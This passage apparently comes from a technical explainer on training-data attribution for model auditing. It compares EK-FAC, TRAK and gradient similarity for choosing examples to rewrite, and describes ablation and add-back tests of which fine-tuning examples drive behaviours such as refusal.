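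They also compared ways of choosing which examples to rewrite in their smallest model. Rewriting the examples chosen by EK-FAC had the strongest lasting effect, while most other methods had effects much closer to that of random selection. The alternatives included *TRAK*, which compresses gradients, and uncompressed gradient similarity. *TRAK* and EK-FAC differ in more than compression, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap between them a longer sketch would close.

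When removing highly ranked examples has no effect, the behaviour may not depend on a small set of examples. In the Alignment Forum post's tests, removing them reliably reduced only one of seven behaviours, refusal. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the others, which suggests that the model had acquired them before fine-tuning. Refusal didn't appear after coding-only training, but it returned when the researchers added back the quarter of examples that a judge or probe had ranked highest. Adding suspected examples to a dataset that doesn't produce the behaviour is therefore a useful complement to removing them. If neither change has an effect, the auditor should repeat the test with uncompressed scores before concluding that the sketch is at fault.
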